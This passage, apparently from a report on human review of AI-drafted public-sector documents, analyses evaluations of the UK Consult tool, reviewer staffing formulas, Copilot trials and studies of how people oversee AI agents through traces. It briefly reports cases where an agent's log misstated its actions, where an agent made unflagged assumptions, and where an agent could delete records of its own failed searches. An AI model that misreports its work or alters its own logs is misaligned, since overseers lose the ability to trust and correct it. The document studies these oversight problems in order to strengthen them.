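Campaigns therefore supplied 48,345 of the 50,114 responses, or 96%. The Commission considered the 4,146 responses from the last two campaigns in the table separately because they did not follow its questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent in their own formats, but responses that members of the public sent through campaign surveys may have been processed only by Consult.

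Checking a sample was a reasonable choice, since a well-chosen sample shows how often the mapping goes wrong. But reviewers cannot find an unusual reply outside the sample. *Insights*, i.AI's web page of evaluations, dates this evaluation 15 April 2025, eight days before the call for evidence closed. If that date is right, the sample could not have included the last responses to arrive.

### Why 83% and 55% are not comparable

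The UK government also reported that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to find a match for each response and the groups had only one.

*Insights* has the figures for a fairer comparison. Reviewers made no changes to Consult's themes for 64% to 69% of responses. If those are the results for the two groups on the same responses, Consult and both groups agreed on 50% of them. Adding 64 and 69 counts twice the responses where Consult matched both groups, so subtracting the 83% where it matched at least one group leaves the 50% where all three agreed.

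| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Consult and both groups chose the same themes | 50% |
| Consult matched only one group | 33% |
| The two groups matched each other but not Consult | 5% |
| All three chose different themes | 12% |

If the human groups were scored the same way, counting a match with either Consult or the other group, they would score 69% and 74%. Consult's 83% is still higher, but by 9 to 14 points instead of 28. The best place to look for real mistakes is the 5% of responses where the two groups agreed with each other but not with Consult, since two people independently made the same correction.

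The government's other measure, the F1 score, does compare one pair at a time and gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision (*P*), the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, with recall (*R*), the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer chooses A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. For the Water Commission, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

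Even this comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own. Suppose Consult tags a reply about the pool with "cost". One reviewer adds "children" and another adds "transport". Each differs from Consult by one theme, but they differ from each other by two. People who separately edit the same draft often end up closer to it than to each other, even if the draft was mediocre. The figures therefore show that reviewers usually found Consult's mapping acceptable, but not that it was as accurate as one made by people working without it. A blind test, in which reviewers choose themes without seeing the AI's, would check that. The UK government says the Department for Transport tested its own consultation tool both ways.

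### Digital inclusion: faster themes, but people still read everything

In a smaller exercise, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used Consult's underlying software on 800 responses about its plan to help people get online. The software identified the main themes faster, and policy teams trusted its mapping and thought it reduced bias. But according to *Insights*, staff still had to read all the responses after the mapping to write the full report.

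The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025) confirms that people read every response in full and carried out "extensive manual review" alongside Consult and Redbox, a government chat tool that i.AI has since retired. This is probably the right approach for 800 responses. However, it casts some doubt on the government's estimate that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, because an office that still reads every response saves only part of that time.

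### How the Department for Work and Pensions decided whether to use Consult

DWP commissioned evidence before deciding whether to use Consult on all the responses to its disability benefits consultation. In the first round, two people independently checked 1,000 answers to each of 17 questions. In the second, one person checked each of another 70,738 answers. In all, 125 reviewers took part.

In the second round, reviewers left Consult's mapping unchanged 73% of the time, while pairs of reviewers in the first round had agreed exactly 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI takes this as evidence that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The comparison has the problem of a shared starting point, and the two figures also come from different answers. Experts gave further feedback on the themes between the rounds, so some of the difference may come from better themes.

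Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult's most common mistake was missing something a person had said. Readers of the finished summary are also least likely to notice this kind of mistake.

The evaluation also tested whether Consult treated disabled respondents differently. Reviewers changed its mapping for 27.0% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of answers from people who did not. The similar rates are reassuring about the average answer, but a rare concern could still be lost. The test of whether corrections changed the ranking of themes left out any theme that fewer than 5% of answers mentioned. The hoist would have been included, because 90 of 1,200 people (7.5%) mentioned it, but it would have been left out if only 50 had.

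Because the consultation was still open during the main evaluation, reviewers checked another 3,400 answers after it closed. They again left 73% unchanged, and the F1 score rose from 0.816 to 0.849. Other offices could use the same check, which takes little extra work, to find out whether late responses differ from early ones.

On responses from a separate campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging but does not explain the increase. The themes may have improved, or the reviewers may have made fewer corrections. An office deciding whether to permit the tool for campaign responses should find out which explanation is right.

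DWP at least asked the right question at the right time. i.AI evaluated its own product Extract, which turns planning documents into digital records, and reached a less favourable conclusion. It found that the tool often produces a good draft but is not suitable without a user to review and correct it. No Consult evaluation tested checking instructions before drafting or reviewing a sample after release, so the case for those two review points rests more on reasoning than on trials.

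### Ben Green's case for moving oversight to the institution

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that governments rely far too heavily on individual reviewers. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but he found that the research mostly contradicts this. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they override it they often make the result worse.

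Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. A promise of human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can then blame the person at the end of the process, who may have had little power to prevent it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green objects to counting people's presence as a safeguard without evidence that it is one, but he does not want to remove them from decisions.

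Consult offers some support for his worry about false security. i.AI and Nesta, an innovation charity, held 18 sessions in which 144 members of the public discussed the tool. Participants strongly supported it and welcomed its built-in human oversight, according to *Insights*. But in the Water Commission's case the evaluation covered only a sample, which matters to anyone who supports the tool because of that oversight. i.AI also both built Consult and ran the evaluations, so its evaluations are weaker evidence than an independent study.

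One reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify at the time. A reviewer of a document can open the cited report and see whether it supports the sentence. People may therefore be better at verifying a draft than at correcting a risk score, although checking citations does not help with omissions or the weighing of interests. Another reply is that approving a tool cannot reveal that a particular summary gives 64% instead of 53%, so someone still has to check the document itself.

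Requiring democratic approval for every AI use would also be slow, since US agencies alone have thousands. An office could meet most of Green's concern by approving each type of document, with published evidence, and saving full public debate for uses that affect people's rights or money. His strongest point is that an agency should find out whether its reviewers can catch errors before it relies on them.

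### What the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares many of Green's doubts but still gives reviewers a central role. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) focuses on checks while a system is running, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. It deals more with decisions about individuals than with documents, and the EDPS does not present it as legal interpretation.

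The paper adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real authority to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the outcome to be fair. In the pool case, a junior official with access to every reply would still lack real authority if only the supplier could change the list of themes.

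The EDPS gives past examples in which these conditions were not met. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, many staff processed notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Telling staff in either scheme to pay more attention would not have helped much while these obstacles remained.

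The EDPS recommends that organisations provide decent working conditions, enough time for each review and protection for staff who overrule the system. It also wants organisations to assume that a decision is automated if their staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to apply effective oversight on that basis. An office could check for similar reliance on AI drafts by tracking how often reviewers make substantive changes. If they hardly ever do, the drafts may be very good or the review may be a formality, and the office needs to find out which.

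The EDPS also rejects using a reviewer to excuse a defective system. It calls for rigorous testing before use and continued improvement afterwards. This position is close to Green's, although the EDPS says less about who should make the final decision on whether to adopt a system.

### Why one approval is not enough for agents

A permission decision is a poor safeguard if nobody reviews it later. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They asked how these agencies oversee digital projects and considered whether the same arrangements would work for AI agents.

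The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as when a project started or began using new data. After approval, oversight largely stopped. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial, and some officials said they reduced a project's scope before the compliance unit saw it. Teams that included compliance experts from the start reported fewer problems.

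Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents make these weaknesses worse. An agent may search several databases, run calculations and draft a report that spans the responsibilities of several departments, and can take many steps before a compliance unit can arrange a meeting. They therefore want the departments that use agents to oversee them continuously, with a central body coordinating this oversight. Technical teams would test and audit the system, while staff who know the subject would follow its work through screens designed for them.

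The description of current practice is believable, but the evidence is thin. All six officials had taken a course that Schmitz coordinated, and their experience was mainly of ordinary digital projects. The conclusion about agents is largely an inference from the literature. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that when staff both work with an agent and oversee it, the agent may influence how they use their discretion. They conclude that some central oversight will probably have to remain.

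An office can oversee an agent continuously without having a person approve every step. It could require an agent that drafts a report to stop for review after collecting its sources and again after calculating its figures, because later steps build on both. If something seems wrong, a reviewer can use the trace to check the steps in between. The office should also reconsider the permission it gave the agent when the supplier changes the model, when the agent gains a new tool or when staff start using it for another kind of document.

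### A rule for choosing where to review

Three properties of a document can settle most cases, provided that the office has first permitted the tool for that kind of document:

- **Consequence** decides how many documents to check. If a mistake could cost someone money, a right or a service, a person should check every document.
- **Reversibility** decides whether the check must come before release. An office that can fully undo a mistake may check some documents afterwards.
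- **Ease of checking** decides how early to start. If a reviewer could not find a likely error by comparing the finished draft with its sources in reasonable time, the office needs a review point at the step where the error would arise.

The EDPS (2026) follows a similar principle in a checklist on automated decisions, with formal and robust oversight for high-risk uses and lighter checks for low-risk ones.

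| | Routine letter | Consultation summary | Draft regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Usually a small inconvenience | Decision-makers overlook a serious objection | People face a wrongful cost, duty or restriction |
| Reversibility | A second letter corrects it | Easy before the decision, hard afterwards | Slow, and some losses are permanent |
| Ease of checking the finished text | Easy to compare with the file and the policy | Hard, because omissions leave no mark | Citations are easy, but effects and gaps are hard |
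| Where to review | Standard instruction, then a sample after release | Sorting rule, list of themes, a sample of mappings, then the full draft before the decision | Outline, evidence and calculations, then the full draft before publication |

A random sample of mappings is not enough to check the consultation summary. Reviewers should also read replies that the system could not place, replies from small groups with a particular stake, and some long replies to which it gave only one theme. In the pool case, this would give them a good chance of seeing the point about the hoist before the council votes. They should do some of this reading before they approve the themes, while these are still easy to change.

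A draft regulation needs the most review points because its errors arise at different stages. Someone with authority should settle the purpose and main options at the outline stage, including any choice that the law reserves to the responsible official. Subject experts should then check the evidence and figures before the system uses them to write a justification. A lawyer should compare the full text with existing law, which would have caught Kingsland's missing zoning district. A public comment period may expose further mistakes, but the agency should not rely on commenters to proofread.

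Routine letters can need different levels of review, depending on the harm a mistake could cause. A letter that confirms a library's opening hours can be sent without review, with only a sample checked later. A letter that refuses a benefit or gives an appeal deadline needs a check before it is sent, even if the office sends thousands of them, because a person who relies on the wrong date may lose the right to appeal. If a later sample reveals a serious mistake in letters that seemed harmless, the office should check every letter of that kind before sending it until it has found the cause.

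## Estimating how much reviewer time is needed

An office that has to check every benefit refusal before it goes out should work out how many reviewers it needs before it introduces the drafting tool. Once unsent letters pile up, the easiest way to clear them is to check each one faster.

### The time saved on one letter

The calculation compares the old way of producing a document with everything people do under the new one:

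Time saved per document = manual drafting time − (prompting + checking + share needing rework × rework time)

Rework means correcting or rewriting a draft that failed the check. If a colleague already checked letters that people wrote without AI, the manual figure should include that time, or the comparison will be biased against the AI tool.

In an example with invented figures, an official used to write a letter in 30 minutes. With the tool, the official spends 1 minute writing the prompt and 8 minutes checking the draft. One draft in five needs rework, which takes 20 minutes, so rework adds an average of 4 minutes per letter. The new process takes an average of 13 minutes per letter, saving 17 minutes.

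If the check took 25 minutes, the new process would also take 30 minutes and the office would save nothing. This could easily happen if the reviewer had to search a long case file for every statement. If the office cut the check to 2 minutes, the saving would appear to rise by 6 minutes, to 23. But the formula has no term for the errors that a shorter check would miss.

In practice the short check would look even better than that, because a reviewer who spends 2 minutes on a letter finds fewer errors and so sends fewer drafts for rework. The errors the reviewer misses add no correction time, at least until the letter reaches its recipient.

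### What a shorter check costs

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), by an independent researcher, suggests a way to count the missed errors using a model from the theory of searching for lost or hidden objects. If a draft contains an error and the reviewer needs an average of *k* minutes to find it, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*). Each minute of checking therefore adds less to that chance than the minute before.

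If a quarter of the drafts contain an error and *k* is 5 minutes, an 8-minute check finds 80% of the errors, which gives the 20% rework rate in the example.

| Length of check | Apparent saving per letter | Wrong letters sent, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 25 minutes | 17 |
| 8 minutes | 17 minutes | 5 |
| 17 minutes | 7 minutes | 1 |

Cutting the check from 8 minutes to 2 saves about 8 minutes per letter and sends out about 12 more wrong letters per hundred. Dividing the time saved per letter by the increase in the error rate gives what Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, which is about 71 minutes here. If putting a wrong letter right takes more than that in total for everyone involved, the shorter check wastes time overall. A wrong opening hour probably takes less time to put right, but a wrong appeal deadline could take far more.

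An office can use the same model to estimate how long a check should last. If a wrong letter wastes *c* minutes, rework takes *R* minutes and a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the best length is *k* × ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/*k*). With the invented figures, if a mistake wastes two hours, the best length is 8 minutes, and if it wastes ten hours, the best length is 17 minutes. An office should therefore estimate how much time a mistake would waste before it sets a target for checking.

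These numbers are only a planning aid. The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that a reviewer who reads for long enough will find it, but reading longer won't reveal a fact missing from both the letter and the file. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, not on people. The exact results also change if errors are harder or easier to find than the formula assumes.

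### Staffing for 400 letters a day

If the office in the example sends 400 letters a day and each needs 12 minutes of checking and rework, the total is 80 hours a day. With 6 working hours per reviewer, this requires 13.3 reviewers, so a team of 13 would leave ten letters unfinished every day. Prompting takes nearly 7 more hours, which is about one more person's daily work. The office also needs cover for holidays and illness.

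Writing the same letters by hand would take 200 hours a day, or about 33 people. The tool still saves a lot of work in this example, but the office cannot move all 33 people to something else.

Four hundred letters a day is high but plausible for a large department. The UK's Department for Transport receives around 70,000 items of correspondence a year, according to Arundel's *The Write Stuff*. That is about 280 per working day.

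The estimate should use the mean checking time, even though trials often report the median. If nine letters take 5 minutes each to check and the tenth takes 35, the median is 5 minutes but the mean is 8. An office that planned with the median would hire 10 reviewers when it needed 16. It can get a reasonable mean by timing a few dozen ordinary letters, including those that reviewers reject.

AI drafting can also save time without saving money. If a junior official used to spend 30 minutes drafting and a senior specialist now spends 12 minutes on checking and rework, the saving in money disappears once the specialist's hour costs about 2.4 times as much as the junior official's.

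### The Department for Education's letter drafter

The UK's Department for Education (DfE) expects a much larger saving. Its letter drafter searches briefing packs of approved wording and uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a reply. According to *Correspondence Drafter*, a public record the department published in December 2025, the tool should cut the average drafting time from about 30 minutes to one minute. The department receives about 1,000 queries a month and expects the finished tool to handle 800 of them.

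After the draft appears, staff review it for mistakes, edit it where necessary, copy it into a new email, check it again and add the address. The DfE doesn't say how long these steps take, and one minute is hardly enough for them. The 30 minutes needed without the tool included looking through the briefing documents, so officials had read the policy behind a letter by the time they finished it. With the tool, they have to do that reading during the check or skip it.

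In the invented example, AI drafting cuts the total time per letter from 30 minutes to 13, which is 2.3 times as fast. Even if no draft needed rework, the 1-minute prompt and 8-minute check would limit the improvement to 3.3 times. On 800 letters a month, the saving of 17 minutes each comes to 227 hours. Counting only the prompt time would give a saving of 29 minutes each, or 387 hours, because it would leave out the 160 hours reviewers spend checking and reworking drafts.

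The DfE describes its figure as calculated, and the same record states that the tool had not yet entered user testing. Made Tech's *AI powered efficiency at the Department for Education*, an undated page from a company that worked on the tool, makes the more careful and plausible claim that in testing the tool significantly reduced the time needed to produce a first draft, which staff then check.

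Managers may treat drafting time as the whole job. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* reports that the DfE did not answer when asked whether the tool would lead to staff cuts. Jen Persson, who directs the campaign group Defend Digital Me, told the paper that such tools rarely reduce the time and effort of drafting correspondence. She offered no measurements either. If the department cut posts on the basis of 29 minutes per letter, it would be cutting the people who do the checks.

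The time saved also depends on how many people handle each letter. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* describes a process with authors, reviewers and approvers. In the invented example, a new approval step that took 3 minutes per letter would reduce the saving from 17 minutes to 14.

Claims of time savings outside government have the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports a 97% cut in the time needed to draft summaries for applications to test new drugs. It compares measured times of 3.7 and 2.6 hours with an estimated 100 hours by hand. The measured times cover only the work up to the first complete draft.

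*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, adds up the model's running time, an expert's review time and, where the output fails, the time for a person to do the task. This is nearly the same formula as the one above, except that a failed draft has to be completely redone. OpenAI's announcement had said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With review and redoing included, GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, as Lijo points out. The tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 to review. Newer models fail less often, so fewer tasks have to be redone, but a better model does not by itself shorten a full review.

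### What government trials measured

Few government trials have measured how long reviewers take to check AI output. Most report how much time staff saved overall. The evaluations of Consult did time the check and found medians of 19 and 23 seconds per answer, but ticking themes for one answer is a much smaller task than verifying a letter.

The Home Office tested two AI tools for asylum decisions in 2024. One summarised interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Across two eight-week phases, decision-makers logged 334 cases with the summaries and 95 without. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster. The other tool searched country policy information and saved 37 minutes per case. Staff recorded their own times. The Home Office chose the units because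 they were available, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Before decision-makers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute saving also excludes this work, and the Home Office does not report how long it took. Since only 91% of the summaries reached decision-makers, the average saving was about 21 minutes per summary produced. If a specialist needed 21 minutes to check each summary against its transcript, the tool saved no time. A full launch without the specialists would save more time but would leave decision-makers to find the faulty summaries.

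*Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, repeated the savings of 23 and 37 minutes. Another answer, also titled *Asylum* (Parallel Parliament), includes the specialists' check and notes that the Home Office had not yet put the summary tool into regular use.

The Department for Business and Trade timed staff while they worked. It gave short tasks to people with and without Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. A second analyst then scored the results without knowing who had used it. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives these averages:

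| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

There were only 11 sessions across all four tasks, so one fast or careless person could change any of these averages. Even so, Copilot users finished the slides almost 8 minutes sooner but made far more mistakes, which shows why a time means little without an accuracy score.

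In the same pilot, 300 staff kept diaries and estimated that Copilot saved 0.2 hours (12 minutes) per email, but the observed saving was 13 seconds. The emails were different and the observed group was tiny, but a gap this large is a good reason not to base staffing plans on people's own estimates. The diary estimates did account well for rejected drafts, because the department counted time spent on unused Copilot output as a loss. Staff also reported that quality assurance took less time with Copilot for 51% of emails. Nobody recorded how many minutes it took, so it is impossible to tell whether staff were checking efficiently or skimming.

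The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. After adjusting for differences such as job and grade, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, with 25 minutes on writing emails. The department gave out licences first come, first served, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on staff's own reports. It also points out that the cross-government trial behind a widely quoted figure of 26 minutes a day had no comparison group. Colorado's randomised trial, which timed the work directly, found a saving of four seconds per draft.

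An Australian government trial of Copilot in 2024 found that verifying and editing its output cancelled out part of the time it saved, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. Up to 7% of participants said that Copilot added time to their work.

The most useful figure for long reports comes from outside government, where thirteen authors used an AI assistant to write a scientific assessment on climate change. The software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of their time over 104 versions. According to *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 73% of this time went on the phase in which they turned the AI draft into full sections, and the number of references rose from 26 to 79 before they cut it to 67. The log missed any proofreading outside the tool and may have included some idle time. The study did not compare this process with writing by hand, so the figure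 does not show that AI saved time. But it suggests that the Pentagon's five hours for a congressional report is closer to drafting time than to the time needed for a finished report.

### How checks get shorter

The time spent checking each letter can fall without anyone deciding to lower the standard. Suppose three of the 13 reviewers in the invented example leave and the target stays at 400 letters. The remaining ten have 9 minutes per letter instead of 12. If rework still takes 4 minutes, the time for checking falls from 8 minutes to 5. If nobody leaves but the number of letters rises to 600, less than 4 minutes remain for checking. In both cases the office would meet its target and could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every letter.

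Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, draw on a panel of people from industry held at their New Zealand university to describe how AI shifts work from a document's creator to its reviewer. The reviewer used to do about 20% of the work, but with AI does more than 80%. Someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. Some reviewers cope by letting mistakes go. When experts burn out and resign, the junior colleagues who replace them may trust the AI more and approve its work faster.

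The percentages are a panel's impressions, but the last point should worry anyone who manages reviewers by speed, because an office that replaced its experts with faster juniors would see its speed figures improve.

A report by the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes how the loss of experienced staff affected an earlier automation project. Indiana stopped having career caseworkers interview people who applied for food and medical benefits, and used online forms and a call centre instead. The new employees lacked the experience for complex cases and had more documents than they could handle. Refusals rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, which drove many of them out of the profession. The project did not involve AI drafting, and it changed much more than the staff, but it shows how errors in one office can create unplanned work in another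 that nobody counts against the original saving.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time, productivity targets and standardised work make it rational for staff to accept what a system produces. Reviewers fall behind when they stop to question a letter, and they seldom hear about the mistakes they approve. Spatola wants agencies to assess whether how they organise a task leaves enough time for real scrutiny. An auditor can start by dividing the reviewers' working hours by the number of documents they approved. If someone approves 90 letters in six hours, each letter got at most 4 minutes on average, including any rework.

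Even if the average review time is correct, the staffing estimate can be too low because reviewers tire. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) cites long-standing research showing that sustained attention declines over time, so six hours of careful checking a day may be too much to expect. If reviewers can manage only four and spend the rest of the day on other work, the office in the example needs 20 reviewers instead of 13.

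### Capping caseloads and banning batch approval

Naito proposes limiting the flow of AI output to what people can check. He recommends hard caps on the number of cases per day, a ban on approving several at once, and regular changes of task so that reviewers don't get used to one template. He argues that people remain legally responsible for what the system produces, that their capacity to check it is limited, and that economic pressure keeps increasing its output. If all three premises hold, the output eventually exceeds what people can check, and review becomes a formality.

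In the invented example, the staffing calculation would set a cap of 30 letters per reviewer per day (6 hours divided by 12 minutes per letter). With a cap, a shortage of reviewers leads to a queue that managers can see, instead of shorter checks, which they usually can't see.

But a queue also harms people. If the number of letters rose to 600 a day and the office kept 13 reviewers, the queue would grow by 210 letters a day. After 20 working days it would reach 4,200, almost 11 days' work for those reviewers. Someone waiting for a benefit decision may go without money, and a correct letter that arrives after a deadline can be as useless as a wrong one. Returning to manual drafting would make the queue grow faster, because each letter would again take 30 minutes.

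The office therefore needs a rule for what happens when it reaches the cap. A manager could bring in more reviewers, put urgent letters first, or have reviewers check only a sample of low-risk letters after release. If that is not enough, a senior official could approve shorter checks for a fixed period and record the reason. Reviewers should not have to decide on their own to shorten checks.

The ban on batch approval is easier to defend for letters that affect someone's money or rights, because approving 50 refusals with one click doesn't show that anybody read each one. Reviewers would waste time opening each of 50 identical letters about a library's hours. Naito excludes everyday low-risk uses and limits his argument to work where mistakes have very serious consequences and no formal or mechanical check can establish the right answer.

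That limit also weakens his case against better tools. He argues that they cannot lift the human limit because somebody still has to check their output. This is convincing when a reviewer must judge whether an asylum seeker's account is credible. It is much less convincing when the reviewer can compare a payment or a deadline with a record, because tools can reduce the time spent looking for the right page even if people cannot read faster.

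The amount of work does not always grow without limit. The number of letters a department has to answer depends on how many it receives, not on how many its software could write. Caps are more urgent for reports and briefings, since an office can decide to produce ten times as many.

In Lijo's model, if a tool halved the average time needed to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for a letter whose errors waste two hours would fall from 8 minutes to just under 6. Wrong letters would fall from about 20 a day to 10. Each reviewer could then handle about 35 letters a day, including rework, so the old cap of 30 would delay people for no benefit. The office should set the cap from measured checking times and measure again whenever the tool changes.

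A more accurate model could in theory make the check unnecessary, but showing this also takes evidence. In the invented example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident of that, the office would need 59 carefully audited drafts in a row without an error. If an error led to ten hours of work instead of two, it would need about 350.

Making errors quicker to find is probably the more realistic aim for now. Some decision-makers in the Home Office pilot said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out the references to keep the pilot technically simple.

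## Linking each statement to evidence the reviewer can open

The references missing from the Home Office's summaries would be hard to add afterwards. A model that summarises a 50-page transcript leaves no record of which page led to which sentence, and if someone asks it later, it may give a plausible but wrong page number. The software around the model therefore has to record the links as the summary is produced.

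### What the agent has to save

Suppose an agent drafts a policy report on the pool closure from the 1,200 replies and some public websites. The table lists what the agent should save.

| What to save | Example | What the reviewer cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage relied on | The exact words of reply 417 | Whether the reply supports the sentence |
| The state of the page or dataset | The file of replies as it stood on 3 March, filtered to people who use a wheelchair | Whether the count of 90 was right when the agent made it |
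| Searches that found nothing | A search for hoists at nearby pools, with no results | Whether the agent looked at all |
| Assumptions | "Nearby" means within ten miles | Whether an official would have made the same choice |

It is easy to forget to record what a page showed, because its web address looks like a complete reference. If the agent filtered a statistics site by year and region, the link may open the unfiltered front page. The site may also have changed since. The reviewer can reapply the filters if they were recorded, and can check a dated copy if the site has changed.

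A full trace contains more than this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, includes instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, stored memories and messages between agents. It separates evidence that supports a statement from steps that only influenced it. For example, the agent might skip the search because it has a stored note from an earlier job that few public pools have hoists. The note helps to explain the draft, but it is not evidence about these pools. A reviewer verifying the sentence needs the supporting evidence, while someone investigating how a mistake arose also needs the note.

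Wang and colleagues also found that few of the systems they surveyed were reported to have any protection against later changes to the trace. They searched by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some relevant work. Still, an auditor should ask who can edit the log. An agent with permission to tidy its own working folder could delete the record of a failed search without anyone intending to hide it, so the log should be kept where the agent can add entries but not change or delete them.

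### Links, summaries, full traces and selected evidence

An office can show this material to reviewers in several ways.

| What the reviewer sees | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | Quick to produce and familiar | The reviewer has to find the passage and recreate any filters |
| A summary of what the agent did | Short | It may describe a search that the agent did not carry out properly |
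| The full trace | Contains the failed searches and changes of plan | Long, with most of it irrelevant to any one statement |
| Selected passages and pages | Takes the reviewer straight to the likely evidence | Somebody or something has to select them, and may leave out what matters |

A link can work even if the source doesn't support the claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent and measured separately whether its sources supported its claims and whether it had cited the right sources. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. But the agent still cited only about 40% of the sources it should have used, and a reviewer could not find the missing ones by opening every link. A larger model would probably do better on both measures.

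Returning the passage saves the reviewer from looking for it. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked answers with passages from two systems or with no passages. When the passages were missing or inadequate, they often went back to searching the document for keywords. Keyword search works for finding a payment or a date, but works poorly for a concern that people expressed in many different words.

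In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) measured how much of a full trace a person needs to see how an agent reached its answer. They collected 96 traces of agents doing tasks on the web, and two of the researchers labelled each step as needed or not. The average trace had about 12 steps across five page visits, of which about three steps and two pages were needed. The rest was mostly scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned plans. Labelling took about 20 hours, even though the tasks were short compared with drafting a policy report.

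### Errors that people missed in ordinary traces

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each to test how well people check an agent's work and whether a better display helps. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web and runs code while the screen shows its plan, actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots.

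In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or timed out, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The aquarium errors are the most relevant to policy reports because they involve a calculation with a missing figure. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. One of the two happened to be watching at the right moment.

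The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

People complained that the traces were long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. They also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One person saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. That is reasonable for recipes, but a council may have a legal duty not to overlook one group in six.

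### Flowchart, citation and specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. Each opened screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted and kept the full trace available beside it.

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the evidence.
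- **Specification** listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

Participants judged three finished tasks for each design, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. They could also say there was not enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

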